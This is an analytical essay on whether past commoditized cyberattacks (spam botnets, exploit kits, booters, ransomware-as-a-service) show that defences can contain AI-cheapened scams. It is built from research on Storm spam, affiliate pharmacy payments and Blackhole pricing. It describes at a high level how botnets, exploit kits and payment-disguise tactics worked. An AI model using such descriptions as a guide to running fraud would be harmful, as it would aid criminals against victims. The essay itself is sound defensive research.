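# What earlier waves of cheap cyberattacks predict about AI and social engineering

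## The question, the terms and the argument to be tested

Social engineering means deceiving people into handing over money, access or information, without breaking the technology they use. Phishing emails are the best-known form, and others include fake investment schemes, calls from a supposed bank and invoices from a supposed supplier. Generative AI, software that writes fluent text in many languages and can imitate voices and faces, has made such deception cheaper to produce. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), a report from UNICRI, the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice, describes criminals using generative AI to enter new countries at low cost, because it helps them adapt old tricks into impersonations that fit the local language and culture.

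Cheap cyberattacks are older than generative AI. By 2020, a person with no technical knowledge could pay as little as $20 to knock a website offline with a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a site or server with traffic until it stops responding. Rolf van Wegberg, a criminologist at Delft University of Technology, gave that starting price in *Outsourcing Cybercrime* (2020) and noted that some sellers offered subscriptions with unlimited attacks. Spam, malware delivery and ransomware also became cheap, at different times. Did defenders adapt well enough each time, and does their record justify optimism now that deception is getting cheaper too?

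### Four attacks that became services

**Spam botnets.** A botnet is a network of thousands or even millions of computers infected with malware that lets a criminal control them remotely. From the mid-2000s, botnet operators sold the capacity to send bulk email to sellers of counterfeit medicines, fraudsters and others who wanted to reach millions of inboxes without infecting any computers themselves.

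An **exploit kit** was software that ran on a web page, checked each visitor's browser for known flaws and used one to install malware without the visitor noticing. From the late 2000s to the mid-2010s, developers sold or rented these kits to criminals who had malware to spread but could not write the attack code.

**DDoS-for-hire sites**, also called booters or stressers, have sold DDoS attacks to the general public since around 2010. Customers only need to pay and enter the target's address. Many are private individuals attacking other individuals.

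**Ransomware-as-a-service.** Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attacker demands money to restore them. Since the mid-2010s, developers have supplied the software to partners called affiliates, who break into organisations and share the ransom with the developer.

### What commoditization means

Commoditization happens when an attack that needed skill becomes a standard product or service that anyone can buy. *Plug and Prey* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) uses two tests for it from economics. Buyers must be able to switch between sellers without losing anything, and the sellers must compete with one another. A booter, a service that floods a target with traffic, passes both tests because one flood works much like another. Malware written for one particular network fails them because the buyer depends on the person who wrote it. When an attack passes, would-be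 criminals no longer need the skill to build it themselves and can decide, as any business does, whether to make a part or buy it.

A tool can fall in price without being commoditized. Zeus, a program for stealing online banking credentials, originally cost $8,000. According to SecurityWeek's *Understanding the Evolution of Cybercrime to Predict its Future*, competition from a rival program brought the price down to around $500, and in 2011 someone leaked the source code, which made it effectively free. Anyone with a free copy still had to configure it, spread it and get money out of the compromised accounts. Commoditization came when providers began doing this work for customers. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes a market in which providers set up, configure and maintain banking malware. It places this market within a wider move from selling tools,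 which buyers must learn to use, to renting out services that need no technical skill.

Automation, by contrast, means that a machine takes over a step that a person used to do. A gang can automate its own work without selling anything to others, in which case it gets more done but the number of criminals stays the same. The distinction matters for AI because the same model could save an established fraud gang some wages or give a complete beginner a working scam.

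Van Wegberg and colleagues studied how much of cybercrime a buyer could get ready-made on eight anonymous online marketplaces, from the original Silk Road to AlphaBay, between 2011 and 2017. They split the main criminal business models, such as extortion, card fraud and social engineering scams, into 13 components that a criminal might want to buy. They then trained a classifier on 1,500 hand-labelled listings, used it to sort about 44,000 listings, and treated buyers' feedback as a minimum count of sales.

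Criminals selling components to other criminals took in at least $8 million over the whole period. About 93 percent of that came from cash-out, which turns stolen card details and account logins into spendable money. By comparison, 115 listings for exploits brought in a total of $17,603, and 20 listings for hosting brought in a total of $1,182. The researchers found no offers for three components. They concluded that commoditization is "a spottier phenomenon than was previously assumed".

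One of the three missing components was customer service, which in a scam or extortion scheme means dealing with the victim. The listings for phone services had a similar gap. Earlier research pointed to a demand for people who could trick victims over the phone, but sellers on these markets offered phone numbers, hacked phone accounts and ways around phone security. A fraudster therefore could not easily buy persuasion there.

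Van Wegberg and colleagues acknowledge that their study misses business models that do not suit anonymous marketplaces, such as affiliate programmes and subscriptions. Ransomware-as-a-service runs on affiliate programmes and many booters sell subscriptions, so the study's small totals are weak evidence about either business. Criminals also trade on forums, and Akyazi, van Eeten and Gañán (2021) measured the services offered on one in *Measuring Cybercrime as a Service (CaaS) Offerings in a Cybercrime Forum*. Van Wegberg and colleagues still had to explain why the trade in the parts of a cybercrime operation had not grown much faster. The FBI put ransomware income at over $1 billion for 2016, and the parts of a ransomware operation seemed to be on sale. If buying them had been enough, newcomers should have rushed in and expanded that trade. The researchers concluded that some steps remained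 hard to outsource.

### When a cheaper attack changes anything

A simple formula helps to show what such a bottleneck does:

*profit = attempts × (conversion rate × net take − cost per attempt) − fixed cost*

The conversion rate is the share of attempts that end with the attacker being paid. The net take is what the attacker keeps from each payment after money launderers and other partners take their cut. The fixed cost is what the attacker must spend before the first attempt, including time spent learning the trade.

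Suppose a fraudster sends a million emails a month. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. One recipient in 100,000 pays, and the fraudster keeps $500 from each. An email costs $0.0005 to send, and fixed costs are $2,000. The ten victims bring in $5,000, so the profit is $2,500. The table shows the result of changing one term at a time.

| Change | Income | Sending cost | Fixed cost | Profit |
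|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| Sending becomes free | $5,000 | $0 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Fixed cost halves | $5,000 | $500 | $1,000 | $3,500 |
| Conversion rate doubles | $10,000 | $500 | $2,000 | $7,500 |

Free sending raises the profit by a fifth, whereas doubling the conversion rate triples it. A fraudster who can send for free will want to send more, but if the people who launder the money can handle only ten payments a month, ten million emails earn no more than one million did. Laundering is then the binding cost, meaning the cost or scarce resource that limits how much of an attack takes place, and making anything else cheaper changes little.

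Suppose instead that an email costs $0.006 to send. Its expected income is $0.005 (one chance in 100,000 of $500), so each email loses money on average and nobody sends any. If the cost drops to $0.001, a million emails yield $2,000 after fixed costs, so attackers start sending them. The only difference from the previous case is that here the cost of sending was preventing the attack.

Commoditization mainly lowers the fixed cost. For a beginner, that cost may be months of study, which a rented service replaces with a fee. If lack of skill kept people out, the number of attackers should jump. If the hard part was getting paid, many newcomers will earn nothing and give up. The formula fits attackers who want money, but not all of them do. Someone who spends $20 to knock a rival out of an online game has no income from the attack for a defender to cut off.

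### How to tell whether defence kept up

Defensive adaptation covers the changes that defenders make in response to an attack, whether in technology, law, policing or everyday habits. It is adequate if it keeps harm per user from rising lastingly, at a cost below the harm it prevents. The word "lastingly" leaves room for a few bad years at the start. Judging a case by this standard takes five measurements:

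- attack volume, the number of attempts;
- harm, the money, time and service that victims lose;
- harm per user, which divides the harm by the number of people exposed, or by the value of the activity at risk;
- lag, the time between an attack becoming cheap and an effective defence being widely in place;
- the cost of the defence itself.

The number of attacks and the harm they cause can change separately. A spam filter keeps most spam out of sight without stopping anyone from sending it. This is absorption, in which attacks continue but lose most of their effect. Anyone who counted only attempts would consider such a defence a failure.

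Harm can also move through displacement, which happens when attackers switch to another method, target or service because a defender has closed the first one. In the marketplace data, trade dipped after Silk Road closed in 2013, but four new markets took over the business within months. Displacement can be cheap. Criminals who infect computers to order once charged $130 to put malware on 1,000 machines in the United States, so a botnet operator who lost 20,000 machines could replace them for $2,600, and for far less in Asia. Defenders do better when they control a chokepoint, a resource that many attacks depend on and that a few parties control, such as a browser or a bank that processes payments.

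Harm per user can fall even while total harm rises. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), a follow-up to a 2012 study by the same researchers, found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value over those seven years but had fallen slightly as a proportion of all payments. One of the researchers, Richard Clayton, concluded on the final slide of a talk that "we're winning", because card sales had risen even more than fraud (relayed by Schneier, 2019, in *The Cost of Cybercrime*). By the definition above, Clayton had a point, at least for that one crime, although more people lost money.

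Police statistics are also difficult to use because they depend on victims reporting crimes. In the survey behind the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (2026), cybercrime overall decreased while fraud and scams increased. More respondents fell victim to pure ransomware, yet reporting to the authorities dropped among malware victims. A count of police reports could easily have shown the wrong trend.

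### What defence costs, and how far to trust the figures

*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known attempt to compare the cost of defence with criminals' income. The UK Ministry of Defence requested it after a government-commissioned report put Britain's annual loss from cybercrime at £27 billion, a figure that many doubted. The paper separates what criminals earn from three kinds of cost to society. Direct losses fall on the victims. Indirect losses fall on everyone, for instance when people avoid online banking out of fear. Defence costs include antivirus software, filters, fraud detection and police work.

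They found that old frauds that had moved online, such as tax and welfare fraud, cost each citizen a few hundred dollars a year, while payment card fraud and similar crimes cost a few tens of dollars. Purely new computer crimes earned criminals perhaps a couple of dollars per citizen, but indirect and defence costs were at least ten times as high. One botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on spam prevention. Even if the other two thirds of spam earned money at the same rate, prevention cost more than a hundred times what the spammers made.

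Anderson and colleagues concluded that countries should spend less on antivirus and firewalls and much more on catching criminals. By their rough estimates, antivirus, patching and companies' general defences cost about $14 billion a year worldwide, against $400 million for law enforcement. The 2019 study gave the same advice and found nearly the same pattern. Clayton (2020) summed up the 2012 result in slides as about 10 cents per person for cybercrime and about $100 for defence, and called the 2019 result "pretty much the same".

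These ratios do not prove waste. Low criminal income alongside high defence spending could mean that the money was badly spent, or that the defences worked and made crime unprofitable. Accounts do not record the harm that a filter prevented, so judging whether a defence cost less than that harm requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. The 2012 study does not try to make this estimate for spam. The researchers also warned that many of their global figures were British ones scaled up, and they refused to print totals for fear that people would quote them without the caveats.

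Other estimates deserve much less trust. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley explain why surveys of losses go wrong. A few victims suffer most of the losses, so a survey of 1,000 people may include only one or two of them. If the survey represents a population of 200 million, each dollar a respondent reports adds $200,000 to the national estimate, and one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion. The errors do not cancel out, because respondents can exaggerate a loss without limit but cannot report one below zero. The US Federal Trade Commission's estimate of the cost of identity theft fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then rose to $54 billion by 2008. Those swings probably reflect survey noise more than changes in theft. In the 2006 survey, the agency discarded two respondents' answers that would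 have added $37.3 billion to the estimate.

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviewed 27 estimates of the annual cost of cybercrime, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Its own estimate is about $500 billion, including about $100 billion of defence spending, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate is based largely on victim surveys of British businesses and American individuals, scaled to the world. Large samples reduce but don't remove the weakness that Florêncio and Herley described. If AI raised the total by 20 percent, or $100 billion, the rise would be a ninth of the width of the confidence interval, and Lukosiute and colleagues accept that the existing data are too poor to detect such an increase directly. Evidence about any single wave therefore has to come mostly from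 narrower records, such as the prices that criminals charge, the payments that researchers can trace and the number of attacks before and after a police operation.

### The argument from precedent

Optimists about AI and crime lean on some version of the following argument, and pessimists usually attack its second half:

1. Each earlier wave of commoditization brought in many more attackers.
2. Defence adapted adequately each time.
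3. It did so for reasons that will hold again.
4. AI-lowered social engineering is the same kind of change.

Therefore the harm from AI-lowered social engineering will be contained, in the sense that harm per user will not rise lastingly.

The optimist needs the first premise, even though it may look like a concession to the pessimist. If few new attackers arrived, the defences were never seriously tested, and the calm that followed owes more to some barrier that stayed high and limited attacks. The slow trade in ransomware parts makes that a real possibility. An optimist could still hope that the same barrier will hold attackers back again, but that would be a different argument, and it would fail as soon as AI lowered the barrier.

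Testing the second premise requires measurement, and the result can depend on the measure. A wave can pass on volume but fail on lag, or pass on harm per user only through tradeoffs nobody would have chosen. Testing the third premise requires identifying causes. If defenders won in one case because a few companies controlled a chokepoint and stood to gain from fixing it, the precedent carries over only if someone has similar control over deception and a similar incentive to stop it.

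The fourth premise is an analogy, and the formula gives a way to test it. Earlier waves mostly lowered the cost of reaching victims or the skill needed to attack a machine. If AI does only that for scams, the analogy is close. If it also supplies the patient, convincing conversation that fraudsters could not buy on the anonymous markets, it may raise the conversion rate as well, or remove the cost that had kept the number of scams down. The targets also differ, because a browser maker can send a fix to all its users within days and nobody can do that for human judgement. Banks and email providers can, however, limit what a deceived person can give away.

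## Spam botnets: sending became almost free, getting paid did not

Spam is the oldest of the four cases and the best measured, because researchers worked inside a running botnet and traced where customers' money went. In the 2000s, advertisers paid roughly 25 cents to $1 for each letter they mailed. By 2008, a spammer could hire someone to send a million emails for under $80, less than a hundredth of a cent each. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), a study of how many people buy what spam advertises, includes both estimates.

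### How a botnet sent spam

Spammers turned to botnets because mail providers had begun to share lists of computers that sent spam and to refuse mail from them. Spammers then needed a steady supply of unlisted machines, and infected home and office computers provided it. Other filters looked for repeated text, so spammers used software that varied every message. They also sent far more, since only a tiny share got through.

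The Storm botnet, which Kanich and colleagues studied, worked like this:

1. A newly infected computer checked whether other machines on the internet could reach it. If they could, it became a proxy, which passed messages along. Otherwise it became a worker.
2. The worker asked for a job. Its request went through a proxy to a master server, one of a handful that the operators probably ran themselves.
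3. The master server sent back a message template, a list of email addresses and lists of words to fill the gaps in the template.
4. The worker produced a slightly different email for each address, tried to deliver them all and reported which mail servers had accepted them.

When a proxy disappeared, its workers soon switched to another, so cleaning individual computers did little damage to the botnet. But the whole system depended on a very small number of master servers.

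### How affiliate programmes split the work

A spammer with a botnet could reach millions of people but still needed something to sell and a way to take payment. Affiliate programmes supplied both. The spammer brought customers to an online shop and earned a commission, typically 30 to 50 percent of each sale. The programme provided the shop's pages and shopping cart, arranged card payments and found suppliers who posted the goods straight to the customer.

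*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) followed this chain from email to delivery. In one example, the Grum botnet delivered an advertisement for Viagra on 27 October 2010. Its link led to a web address registered nine days earlier with a Russian company. A machine in China directed the browser to a server in Brazil, which showed the shop of a Russian affiliate programme. The payment page ran on a server in Turkey, and the customer's money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later, the pills arrived in a white envelope from Chennai, India.

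Customers of these shops usually got a product, even if it was counterfeit or unlicensed. The programmes had a commercial reason to deliver, because a cardholder who receives nothing can ask the bank to reverse the payment, and a shop with too many reversals risks losing its ability to take cards.

### 350 million emails and 28 orders

To measure the conversion rate, Kanich and colleagues infected eight of their own machines, which joined Storm as proxies and relayed instructions from the master servers to the workers. The researchers changed the links in some of the emails to lead to a copy of the advertised pharmacy on their own server. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but the checkout button produced an error page, so nobody handed over card details. Storm's workers would have sent the same emails through other proxies anyway, so the researchers argued that they had only reduced harm.

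Over 26 days in spring 2008, the worker bots tried to send 347.6 million pharmacy emails. The researchers estimated that mail servers accepted 82.7 million of them, or 24 percent, and filters then moved many of those to junk folders. Excluding automated crawlers, the shop had 10,522 visits. Of those visitors, 28 clicked the checkout button, or one for every 12.4 million emails the bots tried to send. Their carts totaled $2,731.88, and all but one were for "male enhancement" products.

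The researchers' proxies handled only about 1.5 percent of Storm's workers. If the rest of the botnet had earned at the same rate, pharmacy spam would have brought in about $9,500 on each active day, or $3.5 million in a year of continuous sending. An IBM researcher had said publicly that Storm's spam was making "millions and millions of dollars every day". Kanich and colleagues warned against using their conversion rate elsewhere, because it came from one botnet and 28 clicks that might not all have ended in payment.

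The researchers ran the same experiment on emails that tried to infect new computers by promising an electronic postcard. About one recipient in 265,000 downloaded and ran the program, which the researchers had replaced with a harmless one. Storm's emails succeeded about 47 times as often when they asked people to open a file as when they asked them to buy something. But an infected computer brought in no money directly, and mostly let Storm send more spam.

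### The profit formula with Storm's numbers

The pharmacy campaign's average order was about $98, so an affiliate who kept half would have netted about $49 per order. The table uses that figure in the profit formula to compare a spammer who rented a botnet at $80 per million emails with one who already owned a botnet.

| Storm's pharmacy emails, 26 days | Renting the botnet | Owning the botnet |
|---|---|---|
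| Emails | 347.6 million | 347.6 million |
| Orders | 28 | 28 |
| Affiliate's income | $1,366 | $1,366 |
| Cost of sending | $27,807 | close to $0 |
| Result before fixed costs | loss of $26,441 | gain of $1,366 |

A renter would have paid almost $1,000 for enough spam to get one $98 order. To break even, the renter needed the price to fall to about $4 per million emails or the conversion rate to rise twentyfold. The owner's fixed cost was building and running the botnet, which Kanich and colleagues guessed would take the wages of two or three good programmers. The affiliate's half of the scaled-up income, $1.75 million a year, could cover those wages and leave a decent profit.

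The researchers inferred that Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy spam for themselves, because the address lists for the pharmacy emails and the infection emails had nearly the same mix of providers, and only the botnet's owners had a reason to send the infection emails. Storm was therefore poor evidence of commoditization in 2008. Anyone could pay for delivery, but the price was too high for this kind of campaign to make money. By 2011, according to Levchenko and colleagues, botnet operators commonly rented their services to spammers, so the barrier may have come down later, but nobody counted how many new spammers that brought in.

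Free sending could not increase profit for a spammer who already owned a botnet. Income depended on how many people ordered and whether the programme could collect their money.

### A business that relied on three banks

Levchenko and colleagues wanted to find the step in the chain whose loss would hurt spammers most. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion links from spam, visited the advertised sites and grouped them by affiliate programme. They limited the study to medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They placed more than 100 orders and worked with the bank that had issued their cards to see which banks received the money.

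Web addresses and servers turned out to be poor targets. One Russian company had registered almost 40 percent of the advertised addresses, but a spammer could move to another registrar and buy new addresses in bulk for under $1 each. Servers were also cheap, and thousands of companies rented them out.

Spammers had few banks to choose from. Three banks took the payments for over 95 percent of the advertised goods, weighted by spam volume, and one bank in Azerbaijan accounted for more than 60 percent. The researchers calculated these figures by assuming that all of a programme's sites used the same bank, which their test orders confirmed with two exceptions. Most banks do not want customers who sell unlicensed medicines. Opening a new account took days or weeks, and the researchers found no provider who promised one in less than five days. When they repeated their orders four months later,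 many programmes had switched banks, but only one bank was new to the list.

The programmes also paid heavily for the accounts they had. An ordinary shop might pay its payment company less than 2 percent of each sale, while a seller in the high-risk category could pay 10 percent or more, plus up to $2 per transaction. The payment company often held back another 10 percent of revenue for three to six months in case customers demanded refunds. A programme that lost its account could lose that money too.

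Levchenko and colleagues proposed listing the banks that process payments for spam-advertised goods and having American banks refuse certain card payments to them. Investigators could update the list with a few test orders faster than spam programmes could open new accounts, which would give defenders a speed advantage they usually lack.

### What happened when card networks closed accounts

A version of this idea went into practice within a year, although brand owners led it and it targeted the seller's account. A company that found its products on a pirate site placed a test order and sent the evidence to Visa or Mastercard. The card network identified the bank that took the payment and told it to fix the problem or face fines. Visa had also tightened its rules in June 2011, classing online pharmacies as high-risk and requiring banks that signed up such sellers to hold at least $100 million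 in capital.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, tracked the effect on 40 affiliate programmes, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling pirated software. They tried to place 676 orders over two years and succeeded with 429. They also knew which accounts brand owners had complained about, and when. Most of those accounts went out of use within 30 days. The table shows what happened when the researchers next ordered from a programme after one of its accounts had gone out of use for any reason.

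| Next order | 185 accounts without a complaint | 48 accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Paid through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly led programmes to switch banks. Failed orders hardly became more common overall, but the two trades differed. Among software sellers, 38 percent of next orders failed after a complaint, against 18 percent without one. Among pharmacies, 13 percent failed after a complaint, against 18 percent without one. Only 16 software accounts and 32 pharmacy accounts had complaints, so the exact percentages mean little.

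Other evidence confirms that the trade in pirated software suffered badly. From November 2011, one large software company complained about every programme it could find, and complained again whenever a programme opened a new account. One programme, OEMPay, told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that "all OEM affiliate programs have closed" (OEM was the trade's name for pirated software). That was a slight exaggeration, as two programmes stayed open by removing the complaining company's products. The company then had no grounds to object to their accounts, and the makers of the other software they sold did not step in.

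Pharmacies were richer and more numerous, and complaints about them were less systematic. One affiliate still complained in March 2012 that Visa "is burning us with napalm". The pharmacies tried several ways to avoid test orders and complaints, most of which cost them sales:

- Some telephoned new customers or asked for a photo of their identity card. One affiliate reported that new customers cancelled as soon as they heard about this, and another that only about 10 percent of orders went through.
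- Others sold generic versions of drugs in place of the famous brands, even though fewer buyers knew the generic names.
- Many disguised their payments. In 2010, nearly 90 percent of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code. By 2012, up to 70 percent carried a false one, such as that of a grocery shop, and a bank that noticed could close the account at once.
- Programmes that lost card payments altogether tried PayPal, Western Union and bitcoin. In the software trade, at least, this did not work.

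McCoy and colleagues measured accounts and orders, but not whether inboxes received less spam. Also, a programme that recognised a test buyer would refuse the order, which then looked like a payment problem. Still, a complaint cost a brand owner a test order of a few tens of dollars and some staff time, while the programme could lose more than $1 million in withheld revenue.

### Filters and botnet takedowns

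Kanich and colleagues added their own email accounts to Storm's address lists to measure how much of its spam got past the large providers' filters. About one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox and about one in 58,000 reached a Yahoo inbox. None reached a Hotmail inbox, because Hotmail refused most of Storm's mail before it entered the system. These rates describe one campaign over a few weeks, and the researchers cautioned against ranking the providers by them. A commercial filter at the researchers' own university let through about one message in 760. The researchers found many smaller mail domains with no effective protection, so how much spam was blocked depended on where a person had an email account.

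Filters lowered the conversion rate for the Storm botnet's operators, and their cheapest response was to send more spam, which added to the traffic that filters had to process. One 2008 estimate put spam at more than 120 billion emails a day.

Takedowns aimed to stop spam from being sent. In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company where several large botnets kept their control servers. Spam around the world dropped sharply, then recovered within months as the operators moved elsewhere. In March 2011, Microsoft obtained a court order and seized the control servers of Rustock, then one of the largest spam botnets. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a blog post by an editor of the journal that published the economists' work below, mentions that global email traffic fell by a third after a takedown in 2009. But the same post puts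 spam at about 100 billion messages a day in 2012, only about a sixth below the 2008 estimate after four years of takedowns, and the two estimates may not have used the same method.

Each response reduced a different term of the formula. Takedowns reduced attempts until the operators rebuilt, which was cheap. Filters lowered conversions for good, but at a permanent cost. Payment pressure reduced the net take, sometimes to zero, as long as someone kept making complaints.

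### What spam cost everyone else

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the shops they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The cost to others was about 100 times the income, and the true ratio was probably higher, since the cost figure covers only the United States and the income figure covers the whole world. However, Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), a blog post by an economist who had discussed the paper at a conference, gives spammers' income as around $300 million, which would lower the ratio to about 67. An earlier draft of *The Economics of Spam* (Reiley and Rao, 2012) found that spam's ratio was three times as high as that of car theft.

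The $20 billion includes the time people waste on unwanted messages, the real messages they miss because a filter misjudged them, spam-prevention services and servers, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Hern (2012), *The economics of spam*. Because of spam, mail providers needed over five times as much server capacity as they otherwise would have. This broader definition explains much of the gap between $20 billion and the just over $1 billion that Anderson and colleagues gave for spam prevention worldwide.

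A rough calculation suggests that the filters were worth what they cost. Suppose that a tenth of the 100 billion daily messages would have landed in American inboxes and that each took one second to delete. Deleting them would have taken about a billion hours a year, worth $20 billion at $20 an hour. The filters would then have saved time worth as much as the entire measured cost of spam, part of which people would have borne even without filters. These assumptions are mine, and they may overstate the savings, because spammers who faced no filters could have earned the same income from far fewer emails.

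### Spam in 2025 and 2026

Spam still made up 44.99 percent of all email in 2025, according to Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025*. That figure includes phishing, scams and emails with malware (Kaspersky, 2026). If spam made mail servers need five times the capacity around 2012, it must have caused about four fifths of their load. A share of 45 percent would mean slightly less than double the capacity. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that spam has become a smaller burden relative to ordinary email.

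Other counts have risen. Interisle's *Cybercrime Supply Chain 2025*, from a consultancy that collects reports of abuse, found that spam incidents had more than doubled over 2024. Reported incidents can rise because more people report them or because spammers spread the same volume over more web addresses. *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026*, from the industry group APWG, describes scams as increasing by phone, email and social media, but does not give a share of email.

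The newest general defence is a set of rules for bulk senders. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required them to authenticate their mail, offer one-click unsubscribe and keep spam complaints below a set level. Google applies the full rules to anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Microsoft introduced similar requirements for Outlook.com in 2025. Authentication lets the receiving server check that an email comes from the domain in the sender's address, which makes it harder to impersonate a bank's domain and easier for providers to block domains that send spam.

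Email authentication doesn't tell the provider whether the sender is honest. A spammer can register a new domain, set up authentication correctly and use the domain until providers block it. Interisle counted 19.5 million domains used in attacks, up from 8.6 million a year earlier, and more than 7.3 million of the 19.5 million had been bought in bulk. These numbers are consistent with attackers buying cheap domains and discarding them, but they don't show that the new rules caused this. Nearly half of email was still spam in the second year of the rules, so if the rules helped, they did so mainly by reducing the spam that reached inboxes, not the amount sent.

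### Did defence keep up?

After a decade of efforts to stop them, spammers still sent about 100 billion messages a day, and botnet takedowns reduced the volume for months at most.

Harm per user looks much better. By 2008, users of the large webmail services saw almost none of Storm's spam, and in 2012 spammers worldwide earned very little per person reached. This judgement rests on separate snapshots, because no study followed the harm to an average user from year to year. It also applies best to advertising spam, since a phishing email that gets past the filter can do far more harm than wasting a few seconds of its victim's time.

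Some defences took longer to arrive than others. Affiliate programmes had dominated the spam trade since at least 2005. The largest mail providers had strong filters by 2008, but the systematic effort to shut down the programmes' merchant accounts began only in late 2011. People whose small mail providers had no proper filter waited even longer for protection.

The defense against spam did worst on cost. Spam cost Americans alone about $20 billion a year in time, servers and services, largely to stop a business that earned perhaps 1 percent of that. The filters probably prevented more harm than they cost, so the adaptation was adequate by the definition used here. But users would have been better off if payment pressure had come earlier and made spam unprofitable.

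Spam botnets only partly support the premise that commoditization brought in many more attackers. Spam volume was enormous, but one botnet sent a third of it in 2010, and Storm's numbers show why renting a botnet was a bad deal for a beginner in 2008. Users' inboxes may have stayed calm partly because few people could make money from spam.

Spam filtering and payment pressure worked under specific conditions. Reiley and Rao note that filtering gets cheaper per user as a provider grows, which helped a few companies to dominate email. Those companies saw enough mail to recognise a campaign quickly, and they lost customers if their filters failed. Payment pressure worked because buyers wanted to use their cards and because software and drug companies could prove that a site was selling their products illegally. A fraudster who persuades someone to make a bank transfer to a supposed relative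 needs no shop or merchant account, and no brand owner has a reason to place a test order.

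## Exploit kits: browsers were hardened and attackers changed method

Storm's operators could infect a new computer only if somebody ran the file they had sent, and about one recipient in 265,000 did. An exploit kit could infect a computer with out-of-date software when its user visited an ordinary website, even if the user clicked on nothing. Defenders eventually closed most of this route on desktop computers, and malware distributors went back to asking people to open files.

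### How a kit infected a visitor

Around 2012, an infection usually went like this:

1. An attacker hid a few lines of code on a legitimate website, usually by hacking it. A malicious advertisement could do the same job.
2. The code sent each visitor's browser through a series of other pages, which made the attack harder to trace, and then to a page where the kit ran.
3. The kit checked the visitor's operating system, browser and plug-ins. Plug-ins were add-on programs, such as Java and Adobe Flash, that ran video, animations and small applications inside a web page.
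4. If the kit had an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for one of those versions, it used it.
5. The exploit downloaded malware and started it. Visitors with up-to-date software usually noticed nothing and came to no harm.

A customer who rented a kit supplied the visitors and the malware, while the kit's author supplied the exploits and kept them current. Some services also bought visitors from website owners, ran them through a rented kit and charged the customer for each installation. One, SellMeYourTraffic, paid website owners $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand visits and passed the visitors to a kit called Blackhole.

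Customers could then steal bank logins, sell fake antivirus software, commit advertising fraud or sell access to the infected computers. The kit's author could leave bank fraud to customers, who no longer had to know anything about browser flaws.

### Nine kits and 32 families of malware

The best measurement of this market comes from *Manufacturing Compromise* (2012), by Grier, Ballard and colleagues. Google gave them 77,353 web addresses that had led visitors to an infection in spring 2012, along with the malware each one installed. A second list, of addresses known to lead to Blackhole and a rival kit called Phoenix, brought the total to 10,308 different malicious programs. The researchers ran programs in a sealed-off environment, grouped those that behaved alike and checked the groups by hand. They measured each kit's market share from Google's list alone, because the second list would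 have exaggerated Blackhole's share.

They found 32 families of malware spreading through web pages. Email attachments in their sample carried only six, mostly worms that were nearly nine years old and whose control servers had long since disappeared.

Just over 47 percent of the starting domains led to one of nine kits. Blackhole accounted for 28 percent and Incognito, the next most common, for 10 percent. Another 49 percent led straight to a malware file, and it was unclear whether a kit had been involved. The paper's summary attributes 92 percent of the malicious addresses to nine kits, but that figure seems to include these direct links, so "about half" is a safer reading.

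Blackhole installed more families of malware than any other kit. Of all the domains that used kits, 77 percent delivered a single family, as one would expect if many separate customers each spread their own malware.

Blocklists were often too slow, because a domain hosting exploits typically stayed active for only 2.5 hours. Google had directly flagged only 22 percent of these domains, and typically took 17 hours to do so. The hacked websites that sent visitors to them had typically been active for 44 days, and the busiest 1 percent of those websites each received at least a quarter as many lookups a day as google.com in the researchers' data.

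### What a kit cost

Szappanos (2012), who worked for the security company Sophos, reproduced the price list of Blackhole's author in *Inside a Black Hole* and noted that the prices had not changed since the kit came out in August 2010. The last row of the table comes from *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013), a post on the journalist Brian Krebs's blog, KrebsOnSecurity.

| Product | Price |
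|---|---|
| Blackhole, 24-hour test on the author's server | $50 |
| Blackhole, one week on the author's server | $200 |
| Blackhole, one month on the author's server | $500 |
| Blackhole, three-month licence for the customer's own server | $700 |
| Blackhole, one-year licence | $1,500 |
| Cool, one month | $10,000 |

Grier and colleagues gave the lowest price for renting an exploit kit as $50 for an hour, and could not explain why a month cost only ten times as much. The price list suggests that $50 paid for a day rather than an hour.

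The same author, known as Paunch, sold both kits. New exploits went into Cool first, and into Blackhole once outsiders had noticed them. An associate of Paunch announced a budget of $100,000 for buying unpublished flaws and exploits. For twenty times the price, Cool's customers mainly got newer exploits. Blackhole was cheap because it could use flaws that software makers had often already fixed, as long as enough people had not installed the fixes.

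Someone leaked a copy of Blackhole in May 2011, but the flood of imitations that security experts feared never came. Paunch had encrypted most of the code and scrambled the names of its functions, so other criminals could not easily modify it. The free copy also lacked the updates that paying customers received. A kit lost value every time people updated their software, unlike Zeus, the banking malware whose source code leaked the same year.

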